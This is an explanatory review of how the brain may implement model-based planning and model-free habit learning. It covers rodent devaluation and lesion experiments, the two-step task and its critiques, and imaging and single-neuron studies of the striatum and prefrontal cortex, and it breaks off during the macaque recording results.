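# Model-Based and Model-Free Learning in the Striatum and Cortex: Dopamine, Redundancy and the Takeover by Habits

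## What separates a deliberate action from a habit?

Model-based and model-free learning are two ways of learning from experience which action to take. A model-based learner finds out what each action leads to and, when a choice comes up, uses that knowledge to work out which action is now worth most. A model-free learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought and favours the one with the highest estimate, without knowing what the action leads to. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that studies how to choose actions to get the most reward. Neuroscientists use them for psychologists' much older distinction between goal-directed actions and habits. Much of their research is about which regions of the cortex and of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, support each kind of behaviour.

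Drummond and Niv point out in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that a driver who has just moved house can plan a new route home from work at once, yet may turn towards the old address while talking to a friend. Planning the new route is deliberate, or goal-directed, because the driver chooses each turn for where it leads and wants to go there. The wrong turn is a habit, triggered by a familiar junction whether or not going to the old address is still useful. Habits form when an action has been rewarded repeatedly in a particular situation, and they can depend closely on that situation, which is why a person can walk home absent-mindedly and still turn left at the right corner.

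Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its consequences and the animal wants those consequences at the moment of choice. A habit is an action that past reward has established and that no longer depends on the current value of its outcome.

The distinction grew out of a dispute in early twentieth-century psychology. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response. On this view, an animal learns to press a lever when it sees it, but learns nothing about the food that pressing earns. Edward Tolman argued that animals learn something closer to a map of routes and destinations. Evidence for his view came from latent learning, in which rats that had wandered through a maze without finding a reward later learned the way to one faster than rats that were new to the maze. But it is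 hard to control what a rat sees at each turn of a maze, and navigation may depend on mechanisms specific to space, so researchers who wanted a cleaner test turned to lever pressing.

### Changing the outcome, or the link to it

A hungry rat pressing a lever looks the same whether it presses to get food or because the sight of the lever triggers the movement. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the pressing changes too.

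Outcome devaluation changes the value of the food. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then taught one group to dislike the food earned by pressing and a control group to dislike the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, report that the lever had earned sucrose pellets and that the experimenters created the aversion to them by pairing eating them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats were given the lever again, but pressing it produced no food, those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

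The food tray had to be empty in that last stage because, if pellets had still arrived, even a rat pressing out of habit could have learned that pressing now brought something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rats could rely only on what they already knew, which was that the lever produced this food and that the food was now bad. Thorndike's account cannot explain how they combined those two facts, since neither the lever nor the act of pressing was involved in the illness. The control rats had also been ill and had also come to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so sickness or a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson found the same result whether the rats met the two foods on separate days or in strict alternation within a session.

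Making an outcome more valuable can also change how often an animal acts to get it. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever for either plain water or a salt solution, when they had no particular need for salt. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats trained with the salt solution pressed more than those trained with water, although the lever no longer delivered anything.

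In the standard rat experiment that Drummond and Niv describe, rats trained for a few daily sessions press less once the food is devalued, but rats trained for perhaps fifteen sessions keep pressing for food they no longer want. Researchers call this persistence a habit. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used a recent version of the test. Their mice pressed for a chocolate or vanilla drink that became available after unpredictable waits averaging 30 seconds. One group trained for two days and the other for seven. To devalue the drink, the researchers let each mouse have its fill of it for 45 minutes before the test. On a comparison day, the mouse filled up on the other flavour, which controlled for fullness. Mice with two days of training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while mice with seven days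 pressed about as much on either day.

A fall in pressing is good evidence of goal-directed control, but continued pressing is harder to interpret because it can have causes other than habit. Balleine and colleagues review several of their experiments in which a single bout of illness after drinking sucrose did not reduce lever pressing until the rats had tasted the sucrose again and found that they now disliked it. Their 2005 study extended this finding to thirsty rats that performed two actions in sequence to earn sucrose. Compared with rats injected with lithium chloride six hours after the session, rats injected immediately afterward performed the second action less the next day, but not the first. In a further experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action too. A rat may therefore keep working for a reward because it has not yet learned that it now dislikes that reward,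 and experimenters need to rule this out before attributing the behavior to habit.

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as ever and breaks its connection with the lever. After training, the experimenter delivers food just as often when the rat does not press as when it does. A rat that presses in order to get food has no reason to go on, and pressing declines. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use the standard measure of the connection:

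ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

The vertical bar means "given". During their training, a key press earned coins with probability 0.6 and holding back earned none, so ΔP was 0.6. In their test, a press still earned coins with probability 0.6, but holding back earned them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3 and each press lost the player money on average. Many animal laboratories use a similar reversal, called an omission test. In Manusky and colleagues' version, a drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

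Visits to the food tray can help show whether animals press a lever less because pressing no longer controls food or because they have lost interest in food. *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* (2026) reports an experiment in which food stopped depending on the lever and came at random, every 80 seconds on average. After eight days the mice pressed less than on the first day but visited the food tray as often as before.

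An animal can pass one of the two tests of goal-directed action and fail the other, so it matters which test an experiment used. Molinero and colleagues cite rats with damage to hippocampal structures, regions important for memory. These rats still responded to devaluation but no longer responded to a change in contingency.

### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning expresses the same contrast mathematically. It describes a task as a set of states, the situations an animal can be in, and the actions available in each state. An action moves the animal from one state to another, sometimes only with a certain probability, and some states bring reward. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the animal can expect if it takes that action in that state. An animal with accurate values only needs to pick the action with the highest value.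 The two strategies differ in how they obtain these values.

A model-free learner adjusts a stored number after every attempt. In the simplest case, where reward follows the action directly, the rule is:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward received, and the arrow means that the right side replaces the old value of Q. The difference in the brackets is the reward prediction error, which is positive when the reward is larger than expected and negative when it is smaller. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate. At α = 1 only the latest reward counts, whereas at a low α the estimate averages over many past rewards, and the weight of each reward shrinks by the same proportion with every later attempt.

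If a rat presses a lever for food worth 1, with α = 0.2 and a starting value of 0, the first press produces an error of 1, which raises the value to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8 and raises the value to 0.36. Each rewarded press closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the value after n presses is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.99 after 20 presses. Researchers call this stored number a cached value, after the computing term for a result that a program stores to avoid recalculating it.

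Most rewards take more than one step to reach. A rat must press the lever and then put its head into the food tray. The error for an earlier step therefore has to include what the next step promises as well as any reward that has already arrived. Daw, in *Multiple decision making systems in the brain*, writes it as [r + V(t+1)] − V(t), where V(t) is the value expected at one moment and V(t+1) the value expected at the next. For actions, the update becomes:

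Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The primes mark the next state and the next action. Many versions multiply the later value by a discount factor just below 1, so distant rewards count for less.

Under this rule, value spreads backwards from the reward. On the rat's first trial, the value of visiting the tray rises to 0.2, but the value of the press stays at 0 because the press brings no food by itself and leads to a step still valued at 0. On the second trial, the press rises to 0.04 because the tray visit is now worth 0.2. On the third, it rises to about 0.10 because the tray visit is worth 0.36 when the press is updated. Some models speed this up. *Metacontrol of decision-making strategies in human aging* uses a version in which another number, λ, sets how much of the final error is passed straight back to the first action. With λ = 1, the press would gain 0.2 on the first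 trial.

A model-based learner stores something else: the probability that each action leads to each state, and the worth of what it will find there. When it has to choose, it multiplies each possible outcome's probability by that outcome's present worth and adds up the results:

Q(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Σ means "sum over all outcomes", and U is the worth of each one. If the lever always yields food worth 1, the sum is 1 × 1 = 1. For a longer sequence, the learner applies the same calculation at every step:

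Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s′) is the reward in s′, and "max" means taking the best action available from then on. The sum runs over all possible next states. The learner must calculate each Q on the right separately, so it in effect explores a branching tree of possible futures.

The transition probabilities have to come from experience too, and another kind of error can teach them. The state prediction error measures surprise at where an action led, whether or not the place is any good:

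state prediction error = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

The error is 0.5 if the learner gave the new state a probability of 0.5, and 0 if it was certain of arriving there. The learner then raises the probability of the state that occurred by a fraction of the error and scales down the alternatives so that the total remains 1. A rat that begins by treating food and no food as equally likely after a press, and learns at a rate of 0.2, would put the probability of food at 0.6 after one press that brings food and 0.68 after two. This calculation doesn't use reward, so the learner can improve its model even when there is no reward to gain, which would explain Tolman's latent learning.

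Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, tested whether people can learn the structure of a task without rewards. Eighteen participants moved through a small decision tree whose branching points were abstract images. Each button press led to one of two images, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. For the first 80 trials, participants pressed the buttons the experimenters told them to press and earned nothing. They learned only afterwards that the three end points paid 0, 10 and 25 cents. A purely model-free learner would have learned nothing from the unrewarded trials and would have had to guess on its first free choice. Thirteen of the 18 participants chose the better button.

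That count alone barely passes the usual statistical threshold, but a second analysis is more convincing. Each participant saw the unrewarded trials in a different random order, and so got a slightly different impression of the probabilities. The researchers fitted their learning model to the later choices using the real orders, then using 1,000 shuffled ones. The shuffled orders gave a worse fit 99.6 per cent of the time, so what people had seen during the unrewarded session did shape their later choices.

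Suppose the rat's food becomes worthless after 20 rewarded presses. The table shows how the value of pressing changes under both strategies, treating the press as a single step. The model-based learner knows from the start what the food is worth and begins with the even odds described above.

| Moment | Cached value | Model-based value |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 1 rewarded press | 0.20 | 0.60 |
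| After 5 rewarded presses | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| After 20 rewarded presses | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Food now worthless, no press since | 0.99 | 0 |
| After 1 unrewarded press | 0.79 | 0 |
| After 5 unrewarded presses | 0.32 | 0 |
| After 10 unrewarded presses | 0.11 | 0 |

The model-based value falls to 0 at once because the food's value is one of the terms in the sum. The cached value stays at 0.99 until a press goes unrewarded, then falls by a fifth with each unrewarded press. The decline in the lower rows also shows why a devaluation experiment needs a comparison group, since any rat will eventually slow down if pressing the lever brings no food. It is evidence of goal-directed control if rats with a devalued food press less than rats that still want theirs, when neither group is getting any.

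Contingency degradation separates the two strategies less clearly than devaluation does. For a model-based learner, the advantage of pressing over not pressing is ΔP times the worth of the food, so it disappears when food is just as likely without a press. But a model-free learner that also stores a value for not pressing would lose that advantage too after enough free food, because each delivery would raise the stored value. Degradation separates the strategies by how quickly behaviour changes, whereas devaluation can in principle separate them on the first press.

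### What each strategy costs

Choosing by cached values takes almost no work. The learner looks up one number for each action and picks the action with the largest. This method does poorly when the world changes, because a cached value is a single total and the learner has no record of how it arose. Drummond and Niv explain that someone who hears that a road is blocked cannot subtract the blocked stretch from the stored value of a route. The value falls only after they drive the route and meet the obstacle.

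Planning, unlike habit learning, can use one new fact about a road or a food to update every value that depends on it, without further trials. But it requires more computation at the moment of choice. With two actions at each step and two possible results of each, a plan five steps deep has 1,024 branches, and a plan ten steps deep has more than a million. Searching them all takes time and memory, and skipping some risks missing the best one. A learner can also combine the two methods, as chess players do when they look a few moves ahead and then judge the resulting position by experience.

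Caching thus allows fast decisions with little computation but is slow to revise, while planning is quick to revise but requires more time and computation for each decision. Caching resembles habit, and planning resembles goal-directed action. Daw, Niv and Dayan's 2005 paper, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed the hypothesis that habits are model-free learning, which other researchers have since disputed. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, the food's current value does not control its pressing, but this does not show that a stored value does. Thorndike's link between stimulus and response would produce the same behaviour without any estimate of value.

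### The parts of the brain involved

Researchers looking for the two strategies in the brain focus on loops that run from the cortex to the striatum, then to the thalamus and back to the cortex. The striatum is the main entry point to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select actions.

Rats need the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, for goal-directed pressing. The ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, is where Gläscher and colleagues found activity that rose with the reward prediction error. The dorsomedial striatum, the inner part of the upper striatum in rodents, corresponds roughly to the primate caudate and belongs to the loop that researchers link to goal-directed action. The dorsolateral striatum, on the outer side, corresponds roughly to the primate putamen and belongs to the loop they link to habit. The tail of the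 striatum, at the rear, receives much of its input from areas of cortex that process sights and sounds. The midbrain dopamine neurons lie in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They release dopamine in the striatum and the prefrontal cortex, and their firing resembles the reward prediction error.

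## How can a choice show which strategy produced it?

Outcome devaluation gives an experimenter one comparison, made after training. To match a person's strategy with brain activity, researchers need hundreds of choices, each giving some evidence of the strategy behind it. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the two-step task for this purpose in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*.

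On each trial, a person first chooses between two Tibetan characters, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and B has the opposite odds. Researchers call the likelier transitions common and the others rare, and these probabilities never change. Each screen shows two more characters, and the person chooses one, winning either a small sum of money or nothing. Each of these four characters has its own chance of winning money, which drifts in small random steps between 25 and 75 per cent, so people have to keep learning. The experimenters told participants that each first choice led mainly to one screen, but not which, and had them practise for 50 trials with other characters.

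Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen, and wins money. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again because A came before the win. A model-based learner values the blue screen more after the win, so it switches to B, which is more likely to lead there.

The reason lies in the weighted sum that a model-based learner uses. If the best option on the pink screen is worth 0.2 and the best on the blue screen is worth 0.8, the two first choices are worth:

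Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38

Q(B) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The table below shows how one trial changes a learner that starts with no preference and chooses A. The best option on each screen starts with a value of 0.5, and the other options have values too low to matter. A win is worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. The model-free learner here updates A directly from the final result (λ = 1).

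| After choosing A | Cached value of A (B stays at 0.50) | Model-based value of A | Model-based value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Common transition, no win | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Rare transition, win | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Rare transition, no win | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The cached value of a first choice depends only on whether the learner won, whereas a rare transition reverses the order of the model-based values. Researchers therefore sort trials by whether the person won and whether the transition was common or rare, then measure how often people repeat their first choice on the next trial, called the stay probability. If wins raise it after both kinds of transition, they infer model-free learning. If wins raise it after common transitions but lower it after rare ones, which statisticians call an interaction between reward and transition,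 they infer model-based learning.

### Estimating the mixture

A person might use both strategies at once. Daw and colleagues allowed for this with a hybrid model, which computes both sets of values and averages them:

Q = w·Q(model-based) + (1 − w)·Q(model-free)

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a purely model-free learner. Suppose the model-based values are 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, as above, but more of the recent wins happened to follow A, so the cached values are 0.6 and 0.4. With w = 0.39, the mixed values are 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, and the person slightly favours A. With w = 0.5, they are 0.49 and 0.51, and the person slightly favours B.

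Nobody can observe w directly, so researchers work backwards from the choices. They first need a rule that turns values into probabilities. The supplement to *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* gives the usual one, which for two options comes to:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)]))

Here β measures how consistently someone picks the option with the higher value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a high β they almost always pick the higher-valued option. The full rule also includes a "stickiness" term, because people tend to repeat their last choice whatever its result. A computer replays one person's trials with many combinations of w, β, stickiness, λ and the learning rates, and keeps the combination that makes that person's whole sequence of choices most probable.

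Daw and colleagues tested 17 healthy adults on 201 trials each and found both patterns. Wins made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so after a rare transition. Fourteen of the 17 showed the effect of winning, ten showed the interaction between winning and transition type, and seven showed both. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the group lay between 0.29 and 0.59. The hybrid model fit the choices better than either strategy alone.

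With the values in the table, a person with a w of 0.39 would favour repeating A by 0.08 after a common win and by 0.05 after a rare one, so this weight does not mean that people usually switched after a rare win. The evidence for planning is the difference between those two numbers, which is small enough that it could have other explanations.

### Habits that look like planning

The usual analysis assumes that a model-free learner stores one value for A and one for B. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated learners that store more than this. They used the original task, in which planning earns hardly more reward than simpler strategies, and a reduced version suited to animals. In the reduced version, common transitions occur 80 per cent of the time and each screen has only one option. One screen gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other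 with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

One of the simulated learners treated the result of the last trial as a cue. It kept separate values of A and B for four situations: a win on pink, a loss on pink, a win on blue and a loss on blue. Over many trials it learned to choose A after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and B otherwise. If it chose A, landed on blue by a rare transition and won, it therefore chose B next, as a planner would. It did this without learning where B leads. Its strategy consisted of four fixed links between a stimulus and a response, so it was a habit in Thorndike's sense.

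Researchers can distinguish this learner from a planner by looking at earlier trials. Only the last trial affects this learner's choices, while earlier trials also affect a planner's, with gradually fading influence. But Akam and colleagues built another learner that this check can't distinguish from a planner. It assumes that one screen is currently the good one and keeps a running estimate of which. If it starts with even odds, a win on pink raises the probability that pink is the good screen to 0.8, and a second win there raises it to about 0.94. It then follows a fixed rule of choosing A when pink is probably good and B when blue is. In the reduced task, this learner won about as often as the planner and made very similar choices. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting both models to the data and comparing the fits. They did this with ten simulated sessions of 10,000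 trials for each learner, far more than any person provides.

Even an ordinary model-free learner showed the interaction in the reduced task. A learner that strongly prefers the correct first choice is likely to have wins after common transitions and losses after rare ones. It is also likely to repeat that choice because of its existing preference, but the analysis wrongly attributes the repetition to the last trial. Akam and colleagues removed the false interaction by adding a term for whether the first choice had been correct. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that fairly small changes to the design can make purely model-free learners produce the pattern taken as a sign of planning.

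These problems probably do not undermine most of the human results. Akam and colleagues point out that people usually complete only about 200 trials, too few to discover such regularities, and that experimenters explain the task's structure to them beforehand. Animals get no explanation and train for much longer, so the risk is greater in animal studies.

### Planning that looks like habit

The opposite mistake may be more common in people. Feher da Silva and Hare's *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners*, published in final form in 2020, argues that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear partly model-free.

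*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018) simulated two planners. One treated a certain first-stage character as unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. The other learned quickly from common transitions, at a rate of 0.8, and slowly from rare ones, at 0.2, as a person might who dismissed rare transitions as flukes. Starting from the values in the table above, a common win leaves this second planner favouring A by 0.16, while a rare win leaves it favouring B by only 0.04. Averaged over both kinds of transition, wins therefore favour repeating A. The standard analysis counts that as model-free influence, although this planner stores no value for A. The analysis classified both planners as hybrids.

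Feher da Silva and Hare then tried to prevent such misunderstandings in people. They kept the probabilities of the original task but added a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. In one version, participants were musicians who travelled by magic carpet to play for genies on two mountains, and in the other they travelled by spaceship. They tested 45 people across the two versions. The median w was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships, compared with 0.39 in Daw and colleagues' original group and 0.27 among 206 people who did a later version with abstract instructions.

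Wins still had some effect of their own in the spaceship version, but the effect carried over to different pictures with the same meaning. This looks like the result of a mistaken model of the task rather than caching, because a cached value should belong to the particular picture that a person chose before winning.

The comparison is limited because the groups came from separate experiments and the new ones were small. Researchers in Madrid later gave 59 people the magic-carpet version with the same instructions and again found a mixture of strategies. Their estimates of w were significantly lower than Feher da Silva and Hare's, and excluding participants who had failed questions about the task made no meaningful difference. The effect of winning by itself, which is the direct sign of model-free learning, did not differ significantly between the two experiments, but the interaction was clearly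 weaker in Madrid. The lower w may therefore reflect weaker planning more than stronger caching.

An experiment in Lisbon and New York also suggests that confusion is only part of the explanation. Its 67 healthy volunteers started a simplified two-step task knowing nothing about its structure. At first, they tended to repeat choices that had won, whether the transition had been common or rare. After 900 trials, only ten showed detectable planning. The researchers then explained the structure to 41 of the others, and 21 of them began to plan, compared with one of the 16 who received no explanation. Yet even in the first session, people had responded faster after common transitions than after rare ones, so they had learned something about where their choices led but had not used it to choose.

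*Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* reports a more direct test of such knowledge. Participants had to move the cursor down the screen to reveal the second-stage picture, so they could save time by heading for where they expected it to appear. Some participants' movements showed knowledge of the transitions even when their choices did not, which means they had a correct model but did not use it to choose.

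People might also plan whole sequences of actions. Akam and colleagues mention this possibility, and *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines it. Someone who treats "A, then the left-hand character" as a single action may repeat the whole sequence after a win. They would choose A again regardless of which screen had followed it before the win, and the analysis would count this as model-free.

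### The signal in the striatum

Daw and colleagues scanned their participants' brains during the task, and the same doubts apply to those results. They expected activity in the ventral striatum to follow prediction errors based on cached values alone. Both strategies give the same error when the money appears, because each learns how often a second-stage character pays. The errors differ when the second screen appears. If A has a cached value of 0.6 and a model-based value of 0.38, and leads to a blue-screen option worth 0.8, the cached error is 0.2 and the model-based error is 0.42.

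A mixture of the two errors fitted the activity better than the model-free error alone, and the model-based part was larger in people with a higher w. That relationship accounted for 28 per cent of the variation among 17 people. Daw and colleagues suggested that planning might help train the model-free system, so that a person could later repeat a planned choice without planning again. They also cautioned that the scanner's signal, which depends on blood oxygen, cannot be attributed to dopamine alone.

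Feher da Silva and Hare's later imaging study, *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023), challenges this result. It identifies flaws in earlier reports of mixed errors in the ventral striatum and concludes that these flaws probably made the results spurious. With more appropriate analyses, it found no evidence of model-free errors in this region during the task. Instructions that led to more correct planning also reduced mental effort, although researchers usually assume that planning takes more effort. If the new analyses are right, the striatal signal in this task is no longer evidence for a separate system that caches values.

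### From w to habits

Even if the hybrid model is correct, w describes only the balance between planning and caching. Suppose each influences someone's choices with a strength of 2, so that w is 0.5. Then w falls to one third if the strength of planning drops to 1 or if the strength of caching rises to 4. A drug or an illness that lowers w may therefore have weakened planning without strengthening the model-free strategy. The separate effects of reward and of the interaction are more informative, as the Madrid results show.

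Fitting can recover w well from simulated choices. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* reports a correlation of 0.82 between the weights used in the simulation and the weights recovered from it. This shows that the method works if people follow the hybrid model, but not that they do. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, trained flexible neural networks on the choices of 54 people to look for strategies that the model misses. The hybrid model predicted the choices of people with low IQ scores less well, but the networks' results suggested that this was mostly because their choices were noisier, not because they used another strategy. Noise also makes it harder to compare individuals. To get steadier estimates, Shahar, Hauser and colleagues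 (2019) added reaction times to the analysis in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*.

The model-free part of the hybrid also behaves unlike a habit. The median learning rate for the first choice was 0.54 among Daw and colleagues' participants. At that rate, the latest result contributes more than half of a cached value, and a result from five choices earlier contributes about 1 per cent. Habits are much more persistent than this. After weeks of training, a rat can keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Habits should also grow stronger with practice, but Daw and colleagues saw no significant trend towards this. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports the same for 33 people who trained on the task.

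If a person understood the task, a low w is thus reasonable evidence that their next choice follows recent wins with little regard for how those wins came about. An experimenter still has to devalue the outcome to find out whether that person would keep working for something they no longer want.

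## Which parts of the cortex and striatum does each strategy need?

Outcome devaluation can also show which brain regions an animal needs for each kind of control. Researchers damage a small region on both sides of a rat's brain, train the rat to press a lever for food, and then devalue the food. If damaged rats keep pressing while intact rats stop, goal-directed control depended on that region. If damaged rats stop while intact rats keep pressing, the habit depended on it.

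### Damage to the striatum

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, tested the dorsolateral striatum this way. Their rats pressed a lever for sucrose on an interval schedule, in which a press produces sucrose only after some time has passed since the last reward. Pressing faster produces hardly any more sucrose, and rats readily form habits on this schedule. After training, the researchers used lithium chloride to give some rats an aversion to sucrose and injected others with harmless salt water. They then returned all the rats to the lever, which no longer produced sucrose.

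Intact rats pressed whether or not they had come to dislike sucrose, but rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less if they disliked it. Both groups had cut their sucrose consumption by similar amounts, so a stronger aversion in the damaged rats does not explain the difference. A second experiment included rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum. Like intact rats, they kept pressing even when they had come to dislike sucrose, so not all striatal damage prevents habits.

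That experiment could not show whether goal-directed control needs the dorsomedial striatum, because even the intact rats were no longer goal-directed when tested. In 2005, Yin, Ostlund, Knowlton and Balleine used training that keeps intact rats goal-directed, with two levers that earned two different foods. Rats with damage to the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum did not favour the lever whose food they still wanted, and did not adjust when the experimenters degraded the contingency between a lever and its food. Damage to the front part had neither effect.

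Together, the two sets of experiments form a double dissociation. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum removed habits and spared goal-directed control, while damage to the rear dorsomedial striatum did the reverse. Rats that have surgery before training may learn the task differently from the start, so researchers have also silenced these regions after training.

Other methods support the same division. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* reports that disrupting dopamine signalling in the dorsolateral striatum also prevents habits from forming, and that neurons there change their activity as a habit develops. *Striatal and hippocampal contributions to flexible navigation in rats and humans* describes recordings from rats in a T-shaped maze. Dorsomedial neurons were active mainly while the rats chose between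 alternatives, and dorsolateral neurons mainly while the rats carried out the action.

None of this shows that the dorsolateral striatum stores cached values, since Thorndike's direct link between stimulus and response would produce the same results.

### Two neighbouring areas of prefrontal cortex

Researchers in Cardiff found a similar contrast in the rat's prefrontal cortex, between the prelimbic area and the infralimbic area just below it. Before training, they injected a toxin into one area or the other, and gave a third group the same surgery without the toxin. Each rat then learned to press one lever for food pellets in one box and a different lever for a sugar solution in a second box. The rats had up to 20 sessions and about 500 rewards with one lever, but at most five sessions and 50 rewards with the other, so each rat had a well-practised action and a fairly new one.

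To devalue a reward, the researchers let the rats eat or drink their fill of it for an hour. They then measured how often the rats pressed each lever during 15 minutes without rewards.

| Group | Lever with about 50 rewards | Lever with about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No damage (10 rats) | Pressed less for the devalued reward | No reliable change |
| Prelimbic damage (10 rats) | No reliable change | No reliable change |
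| Infralimbic damage (7 rats) | Pressed less for the devalued reward | Pressed less for the devalued reward |

All three groups had learned to press at the same rate, so either kind of control was enough to learn the task. Devaluation reduced visits to the food tray equally in every group, and all the rats refused the reward they had just had. The rats with prelimbic damage had therefore noticed that the reward was worth less to them but did not use this when pressing.

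The infralimbic result is harder to interpret. Without this area, a habit may never have formed, or it may have formed as usual but failed to override goal-directed control. The Cardiff researchers preferred the second explanation and suggested that the infralimbic cortex might inhibit the prelimbic cortex after long training. The anatomy gives this some support. The prelimbic cortex projects to the dorsomedial striatum, but the infralimbic cortex projects mainly to the ventral striatum and to regions involved in emotion and bodily responses, not to the dorsolateral striatum. The infralimbic cortex is therefore unlikely to be the cortical half of a simple habit loop.

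### Two kinds of error in the human brain

Lesions show which regions an animal needs but not what those regions compute. Researchers can study this with brain imaging, by looking for activity that varies with one of the quantities in the learning equations. Gläscher and colleagues scanned their 18 participants during the decision-tree task and calculated a state prediction error and a reward prediction error at each step.

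Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex (on the outer side of the frontal lobes) and the intraparietal sulcus (a groove in the parietal lobes, further back) rose with the state prediction error but showed no consistent relationship with the reward prediction error. Activity in the ventral striatum rose with the reward prediction error but showed no consistent relationship with the state prediction error.

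The unrewarded session provides the cleanest evidence because the reward prediction error was zero throughout. Activity still followed the state prediction error in the lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides and in the right intraparietal sulcus. People with a stronger signal in the right intraparietal sulcus made more correct choices once they could earn money, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlations for the lateral prefrontal cortex, 0.28 on the left and 0.38 on the right, were not statistically significant. With only 18 people, though, the differences between these correlations are too small to show that the parietal signal matters more.

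An unexpected picture may also attract attention, which could produce the same activity without any learning about transitions. Gläscher and colleagues reasoned that an unexpected reward, or the absence of an expected one, should attract at least as much attention, so they compared the state prediction error with the absolute size of the reward prediction error. The state prediction error explained activity better in the intraparietal sulcus and, by a less strict statistical standard, in the lateral prefrontal cortex. This makes attention a less likely explanation, but they acknowledged that their design could not rule it out.

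These results separate a state signal in the cortex, which could teach a model, from a reward signal in the ventral striatum, which could teach cached values. They do not show that the two parts of the dorsal striatum use different strategies, because both signals were found elsewhere.

### Single neurons in four regions

In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) compared the regions more directly by recording from individual neurons in two macaques during a two-step task. They recorded 240 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes), 187 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper outer side), 115 in the caudate and 119 in the putamen. About three quarters of the 661 neurons came from one monkey.

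The monkeys chose pictures with a joystick. As in the human task, each first choice led to its usual second screen 70 per cent of the time. The second choice brought a large amount of juice at once, a small amount after a short delay, or no juice and a long delay. Each picture's outcome level stayed the same for five to nine trials and then could change. In simulations that scored the three levels as 2, 1 and 0, a planner earned 1.30 per trial, a model-free learner 1.24 and a random chooser 1.00. The planner therefore earned only about 5 per cent more than the model-free learner.

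Both monkeys used a mixture of strategies, mainly planning. They repeated a first choice more often when a large reward had followed a common transition than when it had followed a rare one, and the pattern reversed after a low outcome.

#### Rewards and transitions

Neurons in all four regions changed their firing with reward size. The effect was strongest in the cingulate, where the signal lasted well into the next trial. The striatal signal peaked earlier, about 508 milliseconds after the monkeys saw the outcome, compared with 589 milliseconds in the two cortical regions. On average, caudate and putamen neurons fired more for larger rewards, while cingulate neurons fired less.

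Caudate and putamen neurons also fired less at the outcome if the previous trial had brought a larger reward. This is what a reward prediction error should look like. If the learning rate is 0.2, the expected reward is a weighted sum of past rewards, and subtracting it from the latest reward gives:

error = r(t) − 0.2 r(t−1) − 0.16 r(t−2) − …

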